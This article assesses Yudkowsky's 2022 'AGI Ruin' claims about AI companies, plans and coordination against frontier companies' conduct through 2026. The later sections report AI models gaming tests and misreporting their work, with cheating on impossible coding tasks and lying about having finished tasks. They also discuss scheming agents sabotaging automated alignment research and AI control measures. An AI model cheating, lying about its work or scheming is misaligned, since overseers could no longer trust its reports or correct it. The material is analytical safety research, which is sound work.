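# The 2022 "List of Lethalities" on AI companies and coordination, checked against company conduct to the end of 2026

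## What the 2022 list said about AI companies and about coordination

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is an essay that the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022. It lists 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone on Earth. AGI here means an AI system that thinks at least as well as people do in every area. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and by his own count had spent twenty-one years on the problem when he wrote the list.

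Most of the items are technical and concern alignment, the task of building a powerful AI system that does not turn against the people who made it. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success: he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects that ordinary science would solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He is pessimistic because of the conditions under which people will actually attempt it, and his argument about companies and governments concerns those conditions.

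### One try and a deadline

In item 3 Yudkowsky argues that engineers' usual method of learning from failure stops working for AI above a certain level of capability. Researchers can study weaker systems and correct their mistakes, but a misaligned system above that level would kill everybody. He calls the first use of a system above that level the "first critical try". In item 4 he adds a time limit, because other developers will reach the same level whether or not anyone has solved alignment by then. He thinks that a deadline with unlimited safe retries, or a single try with unlimited time, would each be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

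These two conditions explain why a mostly technical list includes so much about institutions. In most industries, a company with no plan and nobody looking for flaws in its designs eventually has accidents and changes its ways. If the accident that matters comes only once, people have to find the flaw beforehand by thinking about it, and they have to find it before a less careful competitor catches up.

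Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to the list within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that alignment must work on the first critical try. He rejected the stronger claim, which he thought Yudkowsky often slid into, that experiments before that point can teach nothing about alignment. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, he wrote, and would learn a lot from trial and error. But he also expected that companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. He therefore put a great deal of weight on how AI developers behave, although he found the list badly overconfident about the science.

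### Item 4: joint restraint buys time

In item 4, Yudkowsky argues from the facts that GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models, are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. A given ability therefore requires less and less computing power, so actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power can reach a dangerous level of ability. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do it too.

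He then says that an agreement among all the powerful actors to hold back "just delays this time limit". Removing the limit, he says, would require progress in both computer hardware and software to halt completely across the whole Earth. On how much cooperation existed in 2022, he says only that some of the large actors were led by people who openly disdained all talk of AGI safety. His example is Facebook AI Research, Meta's AI laboratory.

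Items 5 to 7 follow from this. If a careful developer built only weak, safe systems, a less careful one would build a strong system six months later, so the first developer's caution would have no lasting benefit. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, which he offers to show roughly how much power the act would require, not as a proposal.

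Yudkowsky reasoned the same way in a published exchange with an anonymous questioner. He argued that a handful of cooperating projects, or even a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over AGI, could not prevent somebody else from building it three months or two years later. The questioner objected that this still sounded like a failure of coordination, on the scale of humanity. Yudkowsky joked that he had not really been considering a humanity with a collective telepathic hivemind. His reply shows that he thought a worldwide halt, the exception in item 4, would work but did not expect one.

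Readers have often shortened item 4 into a stronger claim. In August 2022 eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went through all 43 items in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They labeled item 4 "Can't cooperate to avoid AGI" and summarized it as saying that the world can't just decide not to build it, which leaves out Yudkowsky's point that cooperation could delay AGI. They apologized in advance for misrepresentations of this kind and mentioned that some of the eight had rated the summaries and not the original wording. Item 4 was among the most controversial in the group. Two of the comments on it raise the same possibility of delay that Yudkowsky had already granted. One of those two also disagrees with him, suggesting that cooperation among Western AI companies might be enough to end the period of acute risk.

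In *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous writer lc judged item 4 of the list "probably wrong". lc argued that the requirements for training frontier models had grown exponentially since 2022 and that making AI models takes the close cooperation of many hundreds of thousands of people. Governments that were serious about it could therefore hold up development for more than two years, in lc's view. A commenter replied by quoting the rest of the item, according to which powerful actors can delay AGI but cannot put it off for good.

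The commenter reads the text correctly. lc's argument still matters for the length of the delay, but it concerns the cost of training the best model of the day, which can rise every year while the cost of matching last year's best model falls. Yudkowsky's deadline in item 4 depends on the falling cost. Christiano called not building powerful AI a difficult policy problem, of a kind that countries have often failed to solve even when the stakes were unambiguous.

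### Items 39, 42 and 43: caution and plans

Items 37 to 43, the last part of the list, are about the people working on the problem. Four of them concern the research field more than the companies: beginners' optimism (37), safety researchers who choose problems on which they can publish a success (38), the claim that hiring geniuses from other fields is futile (40), and the claim that no one else could have written the list (41).

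The phrase "security mindset", which people now often apply to AI companies, appears in item 39. The term comes from computer security and means the habit of asking how a system could fail, or be made to fail, before anyone has shown that it does. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky (2016) explained it through cryptography, where anyone can design a code that they cannot break themselves, so a design earns trust only after other people have tried to break it. Item 39 is about individuals and mentions no company. In it, Yudkowsky says that he noticed the lethal difficulties without prompting, that he has little hope of good alignment work from people who waited for somebody to persuade them, and that he does not know how to teach the ability, which "probably relates to" security mindset. Most of the DeepMind eight disagreed with the item. One of them pointed out in *DeepMind alignment team opinions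 on AGI ruin arguments* that every existing research field makes progress without each member having to come up with all the arguments alone.

Item 42, which opens "There's no plan", does discuss organizations. Yudkowsky writes that worlds that survive have had a written, public plan for decades by this point. In the actual world, he knows of no candidate plan without gaping holes that he can point out at once. He blames the people involved, who "don't have an internal voice of caution" and do not warn themselves about prospective difficulties. Most organizations, he writes, have no plan because he has not taken the time to yell at them. Relatively few even realize that they should, "to look better, produce a pretend plan" that would fool the more deferential effective altruists (members of a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety).

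Item 42 thus mixes a claim about whether plans exist with a claim about whether they are any good. Yudkowsky separated the two soon afterwards, when OpenAI published its approach to alignment. His colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up the reaction in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another MIRI colleague, disagreed with OpenAI's approach of using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but they strongly supported its decision to have a plan and publish it. They argued that writing a plan forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and see what has to change when new information comes in. They did not mind if the plan had branches or was vague about sensitive parts, but they would not count an intention to build AGI first and be conscientious afterwards as a plan.

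They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one, but nobody had shown the companies a draft. Soares guessed that individual employees might have plans, or pieces of plans, that their organizations had not agreed on.

The objections to item 42 are mostly about whether a plan is necessary. It was one of the four items the DeepMind group disagreed with most, and the reason they gave was that a world could survive without the kind of plan they thought Yudkowsky had in mind. Christiano came closer to agreeing. He thought no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration, and he described the prevailing approach as learning about the problem if it turns out to be real and improving from there. He added that a clearer plan made further in advance would be much better if the problem is severe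 and arrives quickly.

In item 43, Yudkowsky says that in a world that survives, he would expect key people to take "internal and real responsibility for finding flaws in their own plans", rather than see it as their job to propose solutions and somebody else's job to prove those solutions wrong. When someone raises a problem that could kill everyone, they would answer with a way to solve it or a reason it should not arise, rather than shrug and wait for experimental evidence. The DeepMind group shortened this to "Unawareness of the risks", which leaves out most of his point, because a company can be fully aware of a risk and still leave the search for flaws to outsiders.

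### The revised version

MIRI hosts a later version of the essay, last updated on 21 May 2025. MIRI kept item 4 almost word for word, including the remark about Facebook AI Research. The numbering now stops at 36. Items 37 and 39 to 42 are gone, so the phrases "There's no plan" and "security mindset" no longer appear. Most of items 38 and 43 remains as unnumbered text, including the sentence that worlds which survive have plans and the passage about finding flaws in one's own plans. A closing note describes the final part as abridged but gives no reason for the cuts, so they are poor evidence that Yudkowsky changed his mind about plans.

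The revised version also contains a comparison with bridge engineering that the 2022 list lacks. It says that the reader will "search in vain", among those who say their goal is AGI, for any effort to find technical faults that matches the effort engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge. It adds that there is some talk about who will control the bridge but none about how strong the steel must be. This accuses AI developers more directly than anything in item 39. Yudkowsky wrote the passage for the economist Bryan Caplan, who posted it in March 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old and Anthropic did not exist, so it is not a verdict on the companies of 2025. MIRI reprinted it with small edits and no new evidence. The 2016 text also gives an explanation that the 2022 items leave out, which is that the incentives that make a developer get today's products working do not make it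 solve the harder problems of later systems.

### Four claims and five companies

Four claims about institutions can be drawn out of this material and compared with what AI developers have done since:

- The plan claim (item 42): there is no written, public plan for surviving AGI that withstands obvious objections.
- The pretend-plan claim (the end of item 42): few organizations even see that they should produce a plan for show.
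- The caution claim (items 39, 42 and 43): the people building AI do not look for lethal flaws in their own work unless somebody prompts them.
- The coordination claim (item 4): if all the powerful actors hold back, the danger comes later but still comes, because weaker actors catch up.

The developers that matter most here are the frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) lists four that have spent billions of dollars pursuing human-level or superhuman AI, which their chief executives have explicitly named as their goal: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind (called DeepMind until 2023); Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Meta. The fifth frontier company is xAI, which Elon Musk founded a year after Yudkowsky wrote the 2022 list.

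## How to turn the claims into questions that the record can answer

Yudkowsky wrote the four claims as part of a warning. The only numbers he attached to them are in item 4, which forecasts that five other actors would catch up with the leader within two years. He also did not say what would show that he was wrong. Anyone checking the claims against companies' later conduct has to decide that, preferably before looking at the record.

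People were already arguing in 2022 about how to score Yudkowsky's forecasts. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, called his record of forecasting technology "at best fairly mixed". Garfinkel's examples included forecasts that nanotechnology would cause near-term extinction and that Yudkowsky's own team could develop AGI before 2010. Others wanted to reserve the term "track record" for forecasts with explicit probabilities, such as those on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Nobody could score the four claims by that standard. A looser standard can still be fair if the scorer makes the awkward choices before checking the record.

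### The procedure

1. Fix the wording. The scorer uses the sentences that Yudkowsky published in June 2022 and not a summary of them. A label such as "can't cooperate" for item 4 drops what he conceded about delay, which is enough to change the score.
2. Separate description from prediction. Item 42 is in the present tense and describes 2022. Item 4 is a mixture, since the two-year figure is a forecast while the remark about Facebook AI Research begins with "at present".
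3. Write a weak and a strong reading of each claim. The strong reading should include everything in the weak one and add something to it.
4. State what would count against each reading before looking at the evidence.
5. Choose evidence that the companies do not control, such as court records, release dates, reports by outside testers and tests that anyone can run on a public model. A company's announcement is good evidence of what it promised but poor evidence of what it did.
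6. Give the score.

A claim has held if its strong reading survives the evidence against it, partly held if only its weak reading does, and failed if neither does. It is not testable if nobody outside the companies can get the evidence needed to decide it. If only the strong reading is untestable, the claim can be rated partly held at most.

The eight DeepMind researchers who rated the list in 2022 often agreed with an item as stated but thought it mattered less for the overall risk than Yudkowsky did, and many of those answers ended up in the middle of their scale. They concluded that they should have collected separate ratings for whether a statement was true and what it implied about the risk. The scale used here could easily repeat that problem, since a score of "held" means only that the statement was true.

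### Weak and strong readings

| Claim | Weak reading | Strong reading | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (item 42) | No frontier company has published a plan for surviving AGI that withstands obvious objections. | No frontier company has published any plan for surviving AGI. | Reviewers working separately find the same serious gaps, and the company does not answer them. | Strong: a company publishes a written plan. Weak: separate reviewers find no serious gap that the company has left unanswered. |
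| Pretend plan (end of item 42) | Few organizations publish anything that resembles a plan. | Few organizations see any need for a plan, even for show. | Companies publish nothing after outsiders ask them for a plan. | Strong: internal papers show that most companies felt they needed one. Weak: most frontier companies publish one. |
| Caution (items 39, 42 and 43) | Companies usually look for a serious flaw only after an outsider or an accident has exposed it. | Companies never look for serious flaws unprompted. | Outside testers or accidents expose flaws that a simple internal test would have caught. | Strong: staff find a serious flaw before anyone outside raises it, and the company acts. Weak: such cases outnumber the flaws that outsiders and accidents expose first. |
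| Coordination (item 4) | If all the powerful actors hold back, weaker ones still reach the dangerous level later. | The delay is only about two years, because five others catch up in that time. | Five other developers match the leader's results within two years, and the cost of matching them keeps falling. | Strong: the followers take much longer. Weak: the powerful actors hold back for years while chips and algorithms improve, and nobody catches up. |

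The weak reading of the plan claim is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote. In item 42, he allowed that candidate plans existed but said that they failed as soon as he looked at them. The strong reading matches the item's opening words, "There's no plan", the part people repeat.

The caution claim can only be tested indirectly. Yudkowsky was writing about lethal flaws, and no one would survive to record a company mishandling one, so the test has to use serious flaws that are not lethal. A company that overlooks these will probably overlook worse ones. But finding them is weaker evidence of caution than it seems, because flaws in current products cost the company money immediately, which gives it a commercial reason to look for them.

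Other industries offer a standard of comparison. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* is by a physicist who worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and an instrument package meant to operate inside the sun's corona. The physicist thinks the comparison contains an indictment of OpenAI and every other group racing to build AGI. It supports the caution claim only if it identifies checks that those engineers perform and the AI companies skip.

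In *AGI Ruin*, the two-year figure in the coordination claim is the time between the leading actor gaining the ability to destroy the world and five others gaining it. Yudkowsky does not say how long an agreement would last, so treating the figure as the length of the delay is an interpretation, though a natural one. Until somebody can destroy the world, a scorer can only measure how long followers take to match the leader on some lesser task and assume that the gap would be similar.

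### Four ways to get the score wrong

Under item 42, a plan counts only if Yudkowsky himself cannot immediately point out gaping holes in it, so nobody else can repeat the test. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's published approach to alignment, for example, but a disagreement between experts does not show that the approach has a hole anyone can see.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out criteria that other people can apply, and grades AGI projects on a scale that runs from "token" through "improving", "adequate" and "excellent" to "unrealistic". The essay appeared on 30 May 2022, just before the list, but Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, so he did not design it around the plans that companies published later. The criteria are still his, so grades that independent organizations give the companies' plans are a better substitute for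 his verdict.

Readers can also test whether an objection is obvious. When Bensinger passed on the challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind, he also asked readers to write down their own objections to OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs, hoping to make the MIRI critique superfluous. If several people find the same flaw without having read each other, it is probably real. Agreement among people who have all read Yudkowsky is much weaker evidence.

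The pretend-plan sentence can make Yudkowsky look right whatever a company does. A company that publishes nothing has no plan, and a hostile reader can call anything it does publish a pretend plan. In 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of its intentions. The blog Astral Codex Ten responded with *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), which asks readers to imagine ExxonMobil releasing a wonderful statement on climate change. The imagined statement calls preventing climate change the company's core value and promises to do everything environmentalists want once the threat becomes real.

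The suspicion may be justified, but publication alone cannot settle it. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is that few organizations realize they should produce a plan for show, so a run of published plans counts against it whether or not the plans are sincere. The best evidence of a plan's sincerity is whether the company ever did something expensive because the plan required it.

Pauses that companies report themselves are hard to verify. Suppose a company announces that it stopped a training run for two weeks because of a safety concern. Outsiders cannot see the run, so they cannot tell whether it stopped for safety or for repairs, or whether the same chips spent the two weeks training another model. The announcement does show that the company wants people to think of it as careful. To count the pause as restraint, a scorer would need confirmation from an outside assessor who has seen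 the records, or a setback that outsiders can see, such as a product that reaches customers late.

Promises can be hard to check when the company decides whether their conditions have been met. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 statement that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing its systems "could shift, in which case we would significantly change our plans". One reader, replying to *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023), took this to mean that OpenAI was basically ready to stop releasing systems continuously. OpenAI gave no measure of the balance there, so no later release could clearly break the promise. It also said it was important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, but there is no agreed unit for that ratio. The cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI mentioned in the same statement, is much easier to check because it is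 a term in a legal document that the company either keeps or changes.

Finally, a claim that was true in 2022 may no longer be true in 2026. In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that most organizations had no plan. His own institute praised OpenAI for publishing one later that year, so his claim could have been right in June and still have lost one of its examples by the end of the year. The plan, pretend-plan and caution claims therefore need separate scores for June 2022 and December 2026. The score for one part of item 42 cannot change. Yudkowsky says there that surviving worlds have had a plan for several decades by this point, and a company cannot meet that condition by publishing a good plan now.

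### What other people expected

The credit Yudkowsky deserves for a correct claim depends on what others expected at the time. Christiano disagreed with him about a lot in 2022, but not much about how companies would behave, and thin plans and failed restraint would not have surprised him. They did disagree about how much researchers could learn from trial and error before the first critical try. The evidence on that question is what companies learn from their smaller failures and whether those lessons apply to stronger systems.

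The DeepMind researchers had more varied expectations, and several were more hopeful about society. One wrote of item 4 that worldwide restraint was very hard and unlikely, but that "extreme things can happen in global politics given sufficiently extreme circumstances". Another mostly disagreed with the item and thought the culture around AI could shift, but admitted disagreeing more on principle than from having seen a stable solution. One researcher came close to a forecast in a comment on Yudkowsky's pivotal act, and thought that a tiny group of people would want to build a dangerously ambitious AGI while the vast majority of the world would support not building it. One rejected Yudkowsky's picture of people who stay optimistic until disaster strikes, because humanity seemed rather risk-averse, and cited the US Food and Drug Administration and overprotective parents as examples.

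The eight were divided on plans and awareness. One thought that, depending on what "plan" meant, either a plan already existed or many surviving worlds do without one. Another mostly agreed that too few people had understood the risks. Victoria Krakovna, who posted the survey and discussed it in the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, later commented that a year of progress on governance had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. These researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky about society itself, as did Katja Grace, who argued in December 2022 for trying to slow AI down. Evidence about agreements can therefore distinguish their views from Yudkowsky's, but evidence about poor planning cannot distinguish Yudkowsky's views from Christiano's.

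Bensinger thought critics were giving claims about society too much weight in the argument for ruin. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds work on AI safety, had said that MIRI's case was almost more about sociology than computer science. He thought it seemed overconfident to people because sociology is not predictable. Stefan Schubert, a researcher, had noticed that only one of Bensinger's ten basic reasons for expecting ruin concerned society's response. Schubert accepted that in a warning, but thought a forecast has to give society's response a lot of weight.

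Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, replied that he needed only weak claims about society. One was that if fifty random large AI companies were able to use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another was that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts to match the size and strangeness of a problem. He called the second an "anti-prediction", a bet that one specific and unusual thing will not happen, which requires no detailed theory of what will happen instead. Even a public panic that banned a good deal of AI would not have refuted him. He thought it might gain five years, or at best twenty, and he would still very much expect catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035.

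Yudkowsky had been just as reluctant to forecast what governments would do. When the researcher Richard Ngo asked him in a written conversation, he said he had no specific beliefs and was only skeptical of political outcomes better than any that had ever happened. Pressed for an example, he agreed that his view ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China on AI before AI had caused any disasters. He was more definite in a September 2021 comment, writing that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, but that nothing close to it would happen before the world ended. He later softened this somewhat, because advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, and controlling it might require only as much cooperation as the First World War did.

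Schubert objected to Bensinger that if doom depends on society's response, and that response is uncertain, then doom is uncertain too. Bensinger agreed there was a tension and said this uncertainty was one of his biggest reasons for having any hope. He still thought the miracle required was so large that he could bet against it without knowing the details.

If Bensinger is right about the structure of the argument, the four claims matter less to the case for ruin than people on either side tend to assume. Companies could be careful planners and still find alignment too hard. But if, as his defense implies, we should expect catastrophe whether society panics or does nothing, then neither response is much evidence of it, and believers cannot cite the companies' bad behavior as strong confirmation.

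### How much a broken promise should count

The same reasoning applies to broken promises. A company might break a public promise about safety because of neglect or commercial pressure. In the first case, its leaders lack an inner voice of caution, as Yudkowsky says. In the second, they understand the dangers well enough, but competitors and investors make the promise too expensive to keep.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that neglect and commercial pressure are equally likely explanations, and ignores all others. The probabilities in this example are invented. A company has a 90% chance of breaking an expensive promise under neglect and an 80% chance under commercial pressure. If the company breaks the promise, the observer applies Bayes' rule and multiplies the odds of neglect by the ratio of these two numbers, which is 1.125. Even odds become 1.125 to 1, so belief in neglect rises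 from 50% to 53%. The observer correctly predicted the broken promise but learned almost nothing about its cause, because commercial pressure made it nearly as likely.

The size of the shift depends on what the promise would have cost:

| What the company does | Chance under neglect | Chance under commercial pressure | Belief in neglect afterwards (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an expensive promise | 90% | 80% | 53% |
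| Keeps an expensive promise | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Breaks a cheap promise | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Keeps a cheap promise | 50% | 90% | 36% |

Commercial pressure gives a company little reason to break a promise that costs almost nothing to keep, but careless leaders may forget it. A missed report that one employee could have written in a week would therefore be better evidence for Yudkowsky's diagnosis than an abandoned pledge that would have cost billions of dollars to keep, even though the pledge matters far more to everyone's safety.

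Many broken promises together are weaker evidence of neglect than they may seem. Five broken promises that were expensive to keep would raise the probability of neglect to 64% if each were independent evidence. The real figure should be lower, because the same competitors and investors put pressure on all five.

Broken promises do count heavily against a third explanation, that companies generally keep their word. If a trustworthy company would break an expensive promise only 20% of the time, an observer who began with even odds between trustworthiness and neglect should put neglect at 82% after one broken promise. The probability of commercial pressure rises almost as much when it is compared with trustworthiness in the same way. Someone who trusted the companies should therefore trust them much less, but should not adopt Yudkowsky's explanation just because he warned them.

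Much of this depends on the assumption that commercial pressure leads companies to break expensive promises 80% of the time. If the rate were only 40%, one broken promise would raise the estimated probability of neglect from 50% to 69%. Evidence from other industries could help settle the rate. Oil companies, for example, also make expensive public promises and face competitors who have not made them.

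## Do the companies have a written plan for superhuman AI?

To count as the plan that item 42 of *AGI Ruin* calls for, a document must be public, explain what the company will do once its models are more capable than the people who check them, and address the obvious objections. Most of what companies publish about safety covers models that already exist or will arrive next. That includes most of their safety frameworks, which set the safeguards a model must have based on what it can do.

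### What the five companies have published

OpenAI published the best-known plan, *Introducing Superalignment*, in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, wrote it. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. They would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Sutskever and Leike acknowledged that people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so they planned to have other AI systems help people evaluate the work. Their team would also search the models' behavior and internal workings for problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. They gave themselves four years to solve the main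 technical problems.

OpenAI broke up the team less than a year later. It still wants an automated researcher, but now for AI research in general. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written when he became a director in September 2026, Christiano (2026) cited the company's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its AI agents do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems.) Kahn also reported that OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. The 2023 idea is less reassuring with this wider purpose, because the agents that were supposed to solve alignment in time now also speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

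Sutskever and Leike addressed where a solution to alignment would come from. OpenAI's newer safety documents deal with other parts of the problem. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents during training. *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

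Google DeepMind's main document is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, from April 2025. They divide the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. Against misalignment they propose two lines of defense. The first is to train the model well, using amplified oversight, in which AI systems help a human judge understand the reasons behind a model's output. Ideally, the judge would decide like someone who understood everything the model had taken into account. The second is security measures, such as monitoring and access controls, that should limit the harm if training fails and the model is misaligned.

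Shah and colleagues at DeepMind assume that AI can surpass human ability and will do so without sudden large jumps, so developers can test their methods on weaker systems first. This is close to Christiano's position in 2022, and Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try applies to both. The DeepMind researchers offer an approach rather than a solution, as their title indicates, and leave many research problems open.

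Anthropic has spread its thinking over essays, policies and research papers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he wanted to begin making a "battle plan" against the risks of AI. By September he had concluded, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he argued, people can make the risks "very small". He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic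 would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in December that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz granted that safeguards solve most of today's systems' problems and that a careless developer can make the risks much worse. But he found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build superhuman AI safely, or would notice if it couldn't. He asked for a much better safety case.

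Amodei's essay was mainly about legislation, so it didn't have to contain a technical argument. But his promise to stop depends on Anthropic being able to detect danger, and it has already failed to do so with weaker models. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

Anthropic's research gives a clearer view of the technical side of its approach. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), the company asked whether language models could help to align themselves, and what people would do once the models became smarter than humans. By August, Anthropic was writing that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". OpenAI had announced the same idea in 2023, though Anthropic presents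 it only as a possibility.

Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, but apparently neither has published an account of how it would align an AI system more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from an American non-profit, credits Meta with provisions about loss of control. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team or any ongoing engagement with the possibility of catastrophe.

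### Using AI to do alignment research

OpenAI's 2023 plan and Anthropic's current research both depend on AI systems doing much of the alignment work, and DeepMind's amplified oversight depends on AI systems helping to check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a critique by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the most careful description of this approach.

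They describe a chain of AI agents, each more capable than the one before. Researchers first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People and many copies of Agent 0 then study how to align Agent 1. They combine the results of their experiments into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1 and uses it to work on Agent 2. The hope is that each increase in capability is small enough for the current agent to help align the next agent.

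In the early stages, people choose the research directions, judge what the results mean and write the safety assessment, while agents write code, run experiments and search for bad behavior. Later, the agents also invent the methods and the measures of success, and write more and more of the safety assessment. By then, people are like a funding body reading reports from the scientists it supports.

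Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways this could go wrong. An agent that is already scheming could sabotage the research. The people and agents together might find no way to align the next agent, though they would know that they had failed. Or they might produce an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. The paper concentrates on the third, which can happen even if no agent in the chain has hidden objectives.

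Yudkowsky's underlying objection, in items 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, is that people cannot check the output of a system that is smarter than they are in the relevant field. Christiano replied in 2022 that checking a result is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research, so people could use alignment research that they could not have done themselves.

Both of them are right about some of the work. Mathematical proofs and code have clear standards of success, and experts usually agree on whether those standards are met. But somebody also has to decide how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one, and people can repeatedly err in the same direction on such questions. Physicists believed for decades in a luminiferous aether that carried light waves, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. Later work usually corrects such mistakes, but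 as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a company might deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the error.

Human alignment researchers make these mistakes too, but there are reasons to think AI agents' mistakes will be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for, and they produce far more work than reviewers can read closely. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own tests of current models, which give some grounds for the worry. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task in 29% of samples.

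Even sound experiments can add up to a bad assessment if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each paper reports a test that a harmless agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time, and that researchers start from even odds. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If there is a one in ten chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets any agent pass, ten passes reduce it only to about 9%. Even if every result is reported accurately, researchers who overlook the possibility of a shared flaw will underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of about ninety.

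Supporters of automated alignment have two main replies. The first is that developers can train agents on research tasks that people can check and rely on the skill generalizing to tasks that people cannot check. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of past honesty tests and so become good at designing new ones. But nobody can directly measure whether the skill has generalized without checking the harder tasks, though a detailed theory of how models generalize might make it possible to predict.

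The second reply is scalable oversight, which includes the amplified oversight in DeepMind's paper. People break a judgment that is too hard for them into smaller ones that they can make. In debate, a well-known version, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person settles only the point that decides the dispute. Breaking up a judgment works best when the pieces fit together like steps in a proof. The pieces of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot recombine those properly. They treat both replies as open research problems and suggest experiments on each. They leave open whether automated alignment can work, but show that nobody yet knows how to tell if it has.

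### Anthropic's August 2026 experiment

The best evidence for the idea comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known kinds of misbehavior in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

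For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote down a method before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then read what the other agents had tried and started again. The agents could not copy the behavior of a stronger model or use test data, and a second AI system read their code to enforce this. Chen and colleagues measured success on three to five benchmarks per failure by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

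share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve. They disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

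The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on all ten failures, according to Anthropic's summary. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

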